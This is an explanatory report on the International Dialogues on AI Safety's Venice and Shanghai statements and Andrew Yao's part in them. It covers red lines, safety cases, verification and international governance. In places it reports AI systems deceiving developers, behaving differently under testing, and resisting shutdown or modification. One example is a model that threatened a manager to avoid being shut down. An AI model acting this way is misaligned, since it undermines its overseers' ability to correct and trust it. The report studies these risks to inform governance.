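# The Venice (2024) and Shanghai (2025) statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Andrew Yao's part in them

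## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and what was Andrew Yao's part?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings that began in October 2023. They produced the Venice statement of September 2024 and the Shanghai statement of July 2025, both joint declarations by senior scientists and governance experts from China and the West about the most extreme risks from artificial intelligence. In Venice, the signatories called AI safety a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country and is not used up by sharing, and asked states to prepare together for emergencies. In Shanghai, they warned that some current AI systems already work against their makers' efforts to control them. Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi in Chinese), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, helped found the series and signed both statements.

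The signatories are mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Alignment is the task of making such a system pursue what its designers and society intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop it. A badly aligned system does limited harm if its owners can still switch it off, so the scientists worry about systems that are both badly aligned and capable enough to prevent that.

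IDAIS is what diplomats call a Track II dialogue, in which people from different countries talk unofficially in the hope of informing their governments, and nothing they agree on is binding. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from a typical one, at which former officials and experts from both countries met off the record in Beijing for four days. IDAIS is usually compared with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes this comparison, and credits Pugwash with contributing to several arms control treaties and winning a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison is generous to IDAIS, which has met only five times, because Pugwash had been running for nearly forty years when it won the prize.

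### Who runs the dialogues, and how a meeting works

Yao convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI staff, 2023), the research non-profit FAR.AI organised the event with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation.

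Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked on that first meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has run the series since. SAIF began as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page on the dialogues, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

SAIF takes no money from AI companies, according to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but people from those companies do sign the statements. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. The separation between unofficial participants and officials is also imperfect, since the Venice signatories include an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, a government body.

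At a meeting, the scientists and governance experts first talk in private and agree on a statement, which they sign. Policymakers then join, and the scientists present the statement to them. In Beijing, the guests on the second day were senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI developer 01.AI. In Venice, the private talks covered early-warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and the guests included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

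This order lets the scientists choose the wording but doesn't commit the policymakers to anything. The officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is weak evidence, because it is the organisers' own account and identifies none of the officials.

The five meetings to date are these:

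| Meeting | Dates | Place | Hosts | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | SAIF, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
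| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Alignment and human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Accounts differ on some of these details. The series' website dates the Oxford meeting to 31 October 2023, the day the statement came out, while Tsinghua AIR gives the dates of the meeting itself. Noema mistakenly places the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The scientists had timed their statement to come out just before that summit. For Venice, FAR.AI gives 6 to 8 September, while SAIF gives 5 to 8 September.

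### The Oxford and Beijing statements

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, which CHAI published in full in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", and they wanted governments to be able to anticipate that risk. Developers would have to register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require frontier developers to submit to independent audits. The signatories also wanted clear red lines, meaning things an AI system must never do or be able to do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and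 before release, that their systems would not cross these lines.

The best-known demand was for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and for government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The signatories did not explain how they chose that figure. They also did not define safety spending, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

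In the Oxford text, the signatories already called AI safety "a global public good", the phrase that later gave the Venice statement its title. The 2023 Chinese version uses a vaguer phrase, *quanqiu de gongtong liyi*, roughly "the common interest of the world". The official Chinese translation of the Venice statement uses *quanqiu gonggong chanpin*, the economists' term for a global public good.

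At Oxford the scientists had asked for red lines without drawing any. Five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they drew five:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking: an AI system must not act to increase its power and influence unduly.
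- Assisting weapon development: an AI system must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: an AI system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: an AI system must not be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

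The deception line is meant to protect the other lines. Regulators test a model to find out whether it could help build a weapon, and the test is worthless if the model can hide what it can do. But a model can lie to users about other matters, or occasionally mislead its testers, without crossing the line.

The list also mixes two kinds of rule. Most of the lines limit what a system is *able* to do, which a developer can in principle test before release. The one on power seeking limits what a system *does*, and it depends on the word "unduly", which the signatories gave no way to measure. The line on self-improvement also has a generous exception, since it allows a company's AI to design its successor as long as the company's staff approve and help.

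To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed national registration of models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, with requirements aligned across countries. An international audit would check each country's rules, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show by thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety, this time addressing both companies and government funders. They described their list of lines as incomplete and meant to add to it at later dialogues.

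### Yao's career and his part in each dialogue

Yao's background is in theoretical computer science. According to Jin (2025), *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he is a Shanghai native who moved to the United States in 1967, won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work in the theory of computation, and returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua. He is the only Chinese winner of the award. The theory of computation studies what computers can do in principle and how much time, memory or communication that requires. Yao also did founding work in cryptography, notably on secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint answer from data that each keeps secret. In his classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing how much money either has.

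Yao has built several institutions in China. 陳 (2026), profiling him for a Taiwanese outlet in *知彼知己*, dates the "Yao Class", his elite undergraduate computing programme at Tsinghua, to 2005 and a sister class in AI to 2019. All three founders of the Chinese AI company Megvii came through the Yao Class. Yao also founded the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears his given name, and in 2024 he became the first dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts him among the policy entrepreneurs behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. His signature therefore carries weight in China for reasons largely unrelated to his own research on AI.

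At Oxford, Yao was a convener and a signatory, and the press release quotes him urging people to "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI". In Beijing he took part and signed, but no separate role is on record. People listed as participants may not have attended in person. FAR.AI names Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing and Nobel laureate, among the scientists who convened in Beijing in March 2024. But Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes Hinton's trip to Shanghai in July 2025 as apparently his first visit to China in its newsletter, *Special Edition*. Hinton probably joined the Beijing meeting remotely, or only signed the statement.

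A group photograph shows Yao at the Venice meeting. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), names Russell, Yao, Bengio and Zhang as the conveners of that meeting. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) names the same four as initiators of the whole series. Either way, Yao was one of the hosts. He also signed the statement, as did He Tianxing, a principal investigator at the Qi Zhi Institute.

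Yao was closest to the organisers in Shanghai, where his institute co-hosted the dialogue with SAIF. Concordia AI lists him as a signatory, along with its own chief executive, Brian Tse. On 24 July, the third day of the dialogue, Yao and Hinton also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the party's top body of 24 officials. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie of Microsoft were there too, according to Concordia AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's English notice, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), names only Hinton among the guests. It describes them as visitors to the World AI Conference, which opened two days later, and does not mention the dialogue.

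Chen spoke of a governance framework that would steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", and the guests praised Shanghai's progress and hoped for stronger global cooperation. Concordia AI points out that the official accounts of the meeting omit which risks came up. SAIF reports that the scientists presented the Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials that week but doesn't name the officials, so Chen may or may not have been one of them. The meeting does show that Yao could sit down with one of the most powerful people in the country in the same week that he signed a warning about AI systems escaping control.

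Yao signed again in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) shows him in the front row with the other three founders. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Heide had led a SAIF delegation to Yao's college in March for talks on AI safety.

Nobody outside the meetings can tell which passages Yao wrote, or whether he wrote any. The sessions are closed, the organisers have published no drafts or minutes, and everyone signs the same text. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice text, calls for "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods", which would let an outsider check a developer's claim without seeing the developer's secrets. This closely resembles Yao's millionaires' problem, but Dawn Song of Berkeley, a leading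 researcher on AI security and privacy who also signed in Venice, could just as easily have supplied the phrase.

### What Yao has argued under his own name

Yao's signed views outside the dialogues begin with *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. He was third among twenty-five authors, after Bengio and Hinton, and the list also included Russell, Zhang and Song. *Managing extreme AI risks* called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, the same share as in the Oxford and Beijing statements. A first version had circulated in October 2023, the month of the Oxford dialogue. Much the same group was writing the paper and the statements at much the same time, so they are not independent evidence of what Yao thinks.

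In June 2025, a month before the Shanghai dialogue, Yao himself went further, saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The *South China Morning Post* reported the remark on 24 June, together with his call for attention to "existential risks". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also includes the remark. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI, so it has a reason to collect such statements. Also on 24 June, Science Net, a Chinese news site, reported a speech in which Yao described a model that had gone through a manager's emails and threatened the manager to avoid being shut down.

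In June, Yao predicted that deception will come with sufficient intelligence, a more general claim than the signatories made in Shanghai. His remark was more cautious in that it was about the future, while they described "some AI systems today". But his example of the threatened manager suggests that he already had present systems in mind as well.

The fullest account of his reasoning is an interview he gave the Shanghai business news service Yicai at the World AI Conference, which Jin reported on 28 July 2025. Yao, a theorist of computation, argued that safety matters all the more with AI because, unlike traditional algorithm design, it lacks theoretical guarantees. The designer of a sorting algorithm can prove that it will put any list in order, but the developers of a large model train it on data and then test it, and no number of passed tests can prove how it will handle the next input.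 The same concern appears in the statements. The Beijing signatories listed mathematical proof among the ways a developer might show that a system is safe, and in Venice they wrote that testing gives "only" a coarse-grained understanding of a model.

In his comments to Yicai, Yao was much less specific about what to do than the texts he had signed. He said that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, was arriving faster than expected. When he raised the danger that people might not be able to control it, he attributed the argument to "several experts". He expected people everywhere to live better as long as safety governance was done well. Jin's report includes nothing from him on registration, audits, red lines or penalties. His one concrete proposal was for Shanghai, which he thought had the timing, location and people to become one of the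 world's most important centres for governing AI safety. None of the dialogues' statements contains that proposal.

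## What did the Venice statement of 2024 ask governments to do?

The scientists met in Venice in early September 2024. The meeting focused on how to enforce the red lines they had drawn in Beijing six months earlier, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 33 signatories. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, and Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed, as did the official from the country's media regulator. Mary Robinson and Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, also signed. Six of the 33 worked for the organisers, SAIF, FAR.AI and the Berggruen Institute. Hinton joined the Venice meeting remotely, according to a New York Times report that Portside's *Sunday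 Science* reprinted, and Tsinghua AIR reports that Fu and two other Chinese signatories did the same.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

The signatories expected AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence within decades, and noted that many experts think it is imminent. If people lost control of such systems or used them maliciously, the result could be a catastrophe for everyone, whichever country had built them. The signatories therefore asked states to recognise AI safety as a global public good and govern the risks together. Nobody yet has the science to control such systems, and it has to be ready before the systems are, so they also asked states to "carve out AI safety" as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. As evidence that rivals can cooperate, they pointed to two intergovernmental summits and the national AI safety institutes that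 followed.

The signatories never defined "public good". Economists use the term in a strict sense that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1954. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives the two conditions: the good must be non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning it would cost too much to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting meets both conditions. Ocean fish stocks are open to all but rival, since every catch leaves fewer fish. A satellite network is non-rival, but its owner can cut off anyone who doesn't pay.

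A world in which no AI system escapes control meets both conditions. If an American laboratory prevents a global catastrophe, it protects Brazilians too, and protecting them leaves no one else less protected. This creates an incentive to free-ride, that is, to enjoy the benefit while others pay for it. Suppose each of ten countries could fund a safety programme for $3 billion, and each programme would reduce the expected harm to every country by $1 billion. A programme is then worth $10 billion to the group but only $1 billion to the country that pays for it. A country that considers only its own interest won't pay, and if all ten reason this way, no programme will be funded.

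The result changes if one country has much more to lose. If a programme would save it $4 billion, it will pay the $3 billion whatever the others do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for such actors and suggests that great powers might be among them. If so, the free-rider problem is less severe than the label implies, though the report warns that great powers acting separately could also speed up the race.

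Companies have a similar incentive to rely on each other's safety work. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes this argument about training data that makes models safer, but concedes that it depends on how customers respond. A company recovers what it spends on safety if its customers pay extra for a reliable product. This works for everyday errors but much less well for catastrophes, because most of the victims would never have been customers.

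So the label fits the outcome, but it fits the means of reaching it less well. As Blomquist and colleagues point out, computing power, research money and specialists are all rival and excludable. Safety knowledge is non-rival, but its owners can use patents or trade secrets to exclude others from it, at least for a while. States may also have good reason to keep it secret, because some safety research makes AI more capable. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers makes the models both safer and more useful, so a country that shares a better way of doing this also helps its rival build better AI.

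Blomquist and colleagues think that states can share incident procedures, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms without this problem. They find technical alignment research and methods for overseeing very capable systems much harder to separate from capabilities. This is a difficulty for the Venice argument, because the "deep and foundational research" that the signatories most wanted falls largely in the second group.

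In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite this precedent for cooperation between rivals in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, then examine the risks of working with a rival in four areas of AI safety. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or let the rival plant a hidden flaw. They judge verification research and shared protocols the easiest areas for cooperation, and shared infrastructure and joint testing of models harder. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon, for instance, requires knowledge that governments guard closely. Bengio and two of SAIF's staff co-wrote the paper, so even people close to the dialogues would limit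 cooperation to part of AI safety.

Other objections are political. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility takes pressure off the few companies and states that build frontier AI. Poorer countries may also see safety rules as a brake on their development, as many of them saw limits on carbon emissions. The Venice signatories partly answered the first objection by putting duties on frontier developers specifically, but they didn't say how rich and poor countries should share the costs.

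### An international body for emergencies

The signatories wanted every state to set up an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed, explained the need for one to the New York Times by asking "who are you going to call?" if models started improving themselves six months from now. Once set up, the authorities would draw up a global contingency plan together.

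A new international body would bring the national authorities together and make sure each state adopted a minimum set of measures. Developers would register their models and disclose information about them. States would also agree on tripwires, conditions that trigger a preset response when a model meets them. Experts and authorities would establish incident reporting and contingency plans, and keep the list of approved practices up to date. Later, the body could set standards for checking that states enforce their own rules. Loss of market access, already proposed in Beijing, could serve as a penalty.

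A minimum standard for every country makes sense for what Blomquist and colleagues call a "weakest link" problem, where one careless country can endanger all the others. Shutting a small economy out of world markets is easy, but that penalty would be hard to use against the United States and China, where it matters most because they lead in frontier AI. Either country could make it very expensive for everyone else.

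The news site Futurism complained that the signatories were vague about the risks and did not say whether the new body would belong to the United Nations. The second complaint is fair, but the first is less so, because the signatories referred readers to the Beijing red lines for the dangers they had in mind. They were vaguest about their largest demand. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks", but did not explain who would decide which models those are or how anyone would stop a state from building one.

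### The Safety Assurance Framework

The second proposal would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines. The signatories wanted early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability indicating that a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but developers would have to submit a safety case before deploying a model above them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

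The signatories did not say where the thresholds should lie, though the choice matters a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy under which the developer identifies possible catastrophes, works out how someone might cause them, and sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" such a plan. Under that wording, a company could argue that its model stays below the threshold because a competitor's model offers the same help.

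States would require regular tests for dangerous capabilities and independent audits before deployment, and auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. The signatories wrote more tentatively that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. A safety case required only before deployment would come too late if the model was already dangerous during training or internal use.

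Developers and authorities would keep monitoring models after deployment. Automated systems would assess each model's behaviour, a central database would record incidents, and operators would report when they built AI into critical systems. Software would check that the assumptions in the safety case still held, and shut the model down if someone ran it outside its intended setting. The signatories suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to the public like that of doctors and lawyers. Countries could have different frameworks, but should make them comparable and recognise each other's.

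### Research that lets outsiders check

Third, the signatories proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for independent research. In the summary, they asked governments and philanthropists to fund this work so that it would stay independent. In the detailed section, they also included corporations among those who should "enable" it, but did not make clear whether companies would pay.

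Apart from basic safety research, the money would mainly fund verification methods. States would first use these to check developers' test results and confirm that promised safeguards were in place. Later they might check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories named three kinds of tool: independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms on AI chips that could help confirm how the chips were used.

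None of this is ready for use between rivals. Bucknall and colleagues say that chip-based checks are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn about its security systems. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, limited this kind of leak by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. If rivals develop a check together, one of them could build in a secret way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

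### How the proposals would work together

In this invented example, a company in country A registers a new model and declares the training run. The agreed early-warning threshold for biological weapons is a score of 60% on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The model scores 40% at first, so limited testing is enough. A few weeks later it scores 65%. The states have made this threshold a tripwire, so the company pauses training and the authority in country A alerts its counterparts abroad.

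The company then writes a safety case, arguing that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a separate filter catches most of what gets through, and that only approved laboratories will have access. Auditors repeat the tests, read the records and interview staff. A panel of experts accepts the case, and the company finishes training and releases the model. Country B doesn't trust country A's auditors, so it uses a verification method to confirm the test results without seeing the model.

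Months later, software finds a copy of the model running outside the approved laboratories and shuts it down. The company reports the incident, and the authorities turn to their contingency plan. The shutdown depends on the software staying in place, and anyone running a stolen copy on a private server, or a copy the company has published for download, can remove it.

### Two versions of the text

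The archived text of IDAIS's statement differs from the one in Noema, whose editor co-founded the Berggruen Institute. Noema presents the recommendations as printed "in full", but some of the wording is different:

| Subject | Archived text | Noema |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the research funds | "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending | "a third of AI research and development" |
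| Safety case | "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" | shows "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner" |
| International work on safety rules | "development and auditing" | "development and eventual auditing" |
| Engineers' duty to the public | states set it by "stipulating" | states set it by "mandating" |

Tsinghua AIR's English copy matches the archived version, and the official Chinese translation matches it on the size of the funds and on quantifying the safety case. The archived version is therefore the better guide to what the scientists agreed on.

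The difference over money is large, since a government could call 5% a significant fraction. A third would go beyond even the Oxford demand, because independent funds would control the money, whereas under the Oxford demand companies would have spent it on their own safety work.

In the detailed section, the Chinese translation renders "tripwires" as *yujing jizhi*, an early-warning mechanism. Such a mechanism might only inform states, rather than commit them to a response as a tripwire would.

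### Can developers write the safety case that the signatories wanted?

The signatories asked for safety cases because they thought testing too weak to guarantee safety, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose the auditors in the example try 1,000 times to get dangerous instructions out of the model and never succeed. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time. Over 10 million similar attempts, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, but 1,000 trials can't show that. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the auditors would need about three million trials without a failure.

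Even that assumes the trials resemble real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some problems may appear only once people use a system in the real world. BISI's briefing on the report, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says models are also learning to distinguish safety tests from deployment. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more trials of the same kind won't help.

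A safety case is meant to give reasons beyond test results for believing that a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The standard definition they quote requires a structured argument and evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The Venice signatories asked for more than this when they called a safety case "a quantitative analysis", because the definition does not require an overall number.

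Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI also fall short of the older practice in how they are developed. Aircraft engineers build the case for an engine from the first design decisions until it goes out of service. AI developers tend to write theirs at the end, and argue mainly that they tested the model and found nothing dangerous. The Venice framework comes closer to the engineers' practice, since it includes monitoring after release and asks developers of the most advanced systems to cover their own incentives and lines of responsibility. But under the framework, the safety case is still mainly something developers submit before deployment.

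Reaching a high numerical level of confidence is a harder problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all have to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 70%. A full safety case has many more components, and some of them are judgements about the future, such as what attackers will try next.

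This calculation treats the components as independent and all of them as necessary. A developer could do better with several separate arguments for the same claim, so that if one failed, the others would still hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the very high confidence needed for catastrophic risks. Ninety-five per cent would not be enough, since it leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the argument doesn't support its conclusion.

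Developers have so far tended to state their conclusions in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman had signed the Venice statement a year earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic also argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an independent evaluator, examined that argument with access to some unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support the claim. The argument therefore failed the Venice test of convincing outside experts, though this doesn't mean the risk was high.

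Companies that build products on frontier models have even less evidence to work with. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. To argue that its robots are safe, the firm would need a safety case for the model inside the agent, but frontier developers do not currently give customers one.

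## What did the Shanghai statement of 2025 say about alignment and human control?

Ten months after Venice, the scientists met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The World AI Conference opened in the city the next day, and Hinton, Yao and Russell spoke there. Gu's report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025), notes that Bengio took part remotely.

The series' website lists 32 signatories, while Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, put the number at "over 20". More than half of the 32 had also signed in Venice. Eight worked for the three hosts (SAIF, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory). Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, took part but is not on the list. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed again, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, signed for the first time.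 Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek signed. Two signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI systems and helps set standards, so the statement had supporters close to the people who write China's rules.

### The claim about present systems

The signatories' central claim was that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Capability is what a system can do, and one clear demonstration can prove it. Propensity is how readily the system does it without being told to, which takes many trials to measure. The claim would be true even if only two or three systems behaved this way and none of them succeeded.

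The signatories then concluded that more advanced systems may deceive people and escape their control. In Gu's summary of the reasoning, existing systems have deceived their developers, so systems more intelligent than people might escape control or fall into criminal hands, with catastrophic results. This is an extrapolation, and a reader can accept the evidence about present systems without accepting the forecast.

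Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* points out that earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future. At Oxford, the signatories had warned that future systems might escape human control, but the present danger they described was that malicious users could easily bypass the safety filters on existing models. In Shanghai, they described the systems themselves as a present problem, though they still described loss of control as a future risk.

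According to the series' website, the signatories backed their claim with several examples and case studies. Gu mentions deception of developers as evidence. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the related example of models that resisted attempts to shut them down or modify them. A committee paper of the California State Assembly also notes that safety researchers have found models behaving deceptively.

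Hinton gave a reason to expect such behaviour in his speech at the conference on 26 July. As Jin and Qian reported, he said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. These aims are connected because an agent can't finish a task after someone switches it off. On this account, a goal that takes time to reach is enough to make a system resist shutdown, even without malice or a survival instinct. The argument doesn't show how strong this tendency will be in a particular model, so it still has to be measured.

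### Was this the first such call?

Gu reported that the Shanghai signatories had called "for the first time" on governments and researchers to ensure the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems. But the Oxford signatories had already called for both in 2023, in a statement that CHAI published in English and Chinese. They wrote that advanced systems "must be demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent", as well as with appropriate norms and values, and in the same paragraph they asked for sufficient human control. The Chinese version uses the same terms that Gu quotes from Shanghai, *duiqi* for alignment and *renlei kongzhi* for human control. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang signed both statements. What changed in Shanghai was the emphasis, as alignment and control became the main subject after taking up only a few lines at Oxford.

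The Oxford wording also left open what should happen when a designer's intent conflicts with society's values. If a company wants its system to keep people online for as long as possible, for example, a system that does so is aligned with the company but perhaps not with anyone else. Agreeing on values is even harder between countries with different political systems. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who advises the British government, is fairly optimistic about such agreement. He argued in an interview with Shao (2026), *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, that societies share some values and that nobody should impose a single ethical tradition.

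The signatories could agree on human control without settling that question. A Chinese official and an American executive may want very different things from an AI system, but neither wants it to lie to them about what it can do.

### Safety assurances from developers

The first of the three requests was for governments to require safety assurances from developers. These would include rigorous evaluations, attacks by "red teams" who try to make a system fail, and monitoring before and after deployment. The scientists had proposed a similar framework in Venice, where they also asked for safety cases.

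Monitoring after release also helps guard against deception, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Shadbolt asked how developers could be confident that a model won't start cheating or pretend to be less capable than it is. Records of the model in real use are less likely to show behavior staged for a test, provided the monitoring is good enough to catch misconduct.

### Red lines on behaviour

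The statement's second request was for global red lines on actions that AI systems must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Most of the red lines from Beijing had instead limited what a system was able to do, and inspectors would have to check limits on behaviour quite differently.

A rule about self-copying could forbid either the capability or only the behaviour. If it forbids the capability, testers put the model in a sealed environment with the necessary tools and try every way they can think of to make it copy itself. A single success breaks the rule, even if the model would never copy itself unprompted. If the rule forbids only the behaviour, a developer may release the same model as long as it makes no copies without permission. Inspectors must then look for unauthorised copies in the outside world, examine the records and work out whether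 a person gave the order.

The capability check has the advantage of coming before any harm. If a system really can't do something, its goals don't matter. But testers may miss an ability that is there, and a capability ban can also rule out useful products, since a model that finds security flaws for attackers can find them for defenders. Similarly, nearly all cars can exceed the speed limit, and governments punish speeding rather than ban the cars. States may find behavioural lines easier to accept for the same reason.

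The comparison fails where a single violation could be catastrophic, because fining a developer after its system has escaped control would be useless. Behavioural lines would therefore have to cover smaller and earlier acts, such as deceiving an evaluator, so that authorities could step in before major damage occurred.

The signatories also wanted the red lines to be verifiable. Proving that a system never crossed one requires complete records from every copy, whereas a single good record can prove that it did. The developer usually holds those records, so a rival state would have to trust them or use the kind of verification methods the scientists had called for in Venice.

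Countries would also need to agree on what counts as a violation. Bengio asked a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without a common definition, one government could record an unauthorised act by an AI agent as an ordinary software fault while another treated it as a violation.

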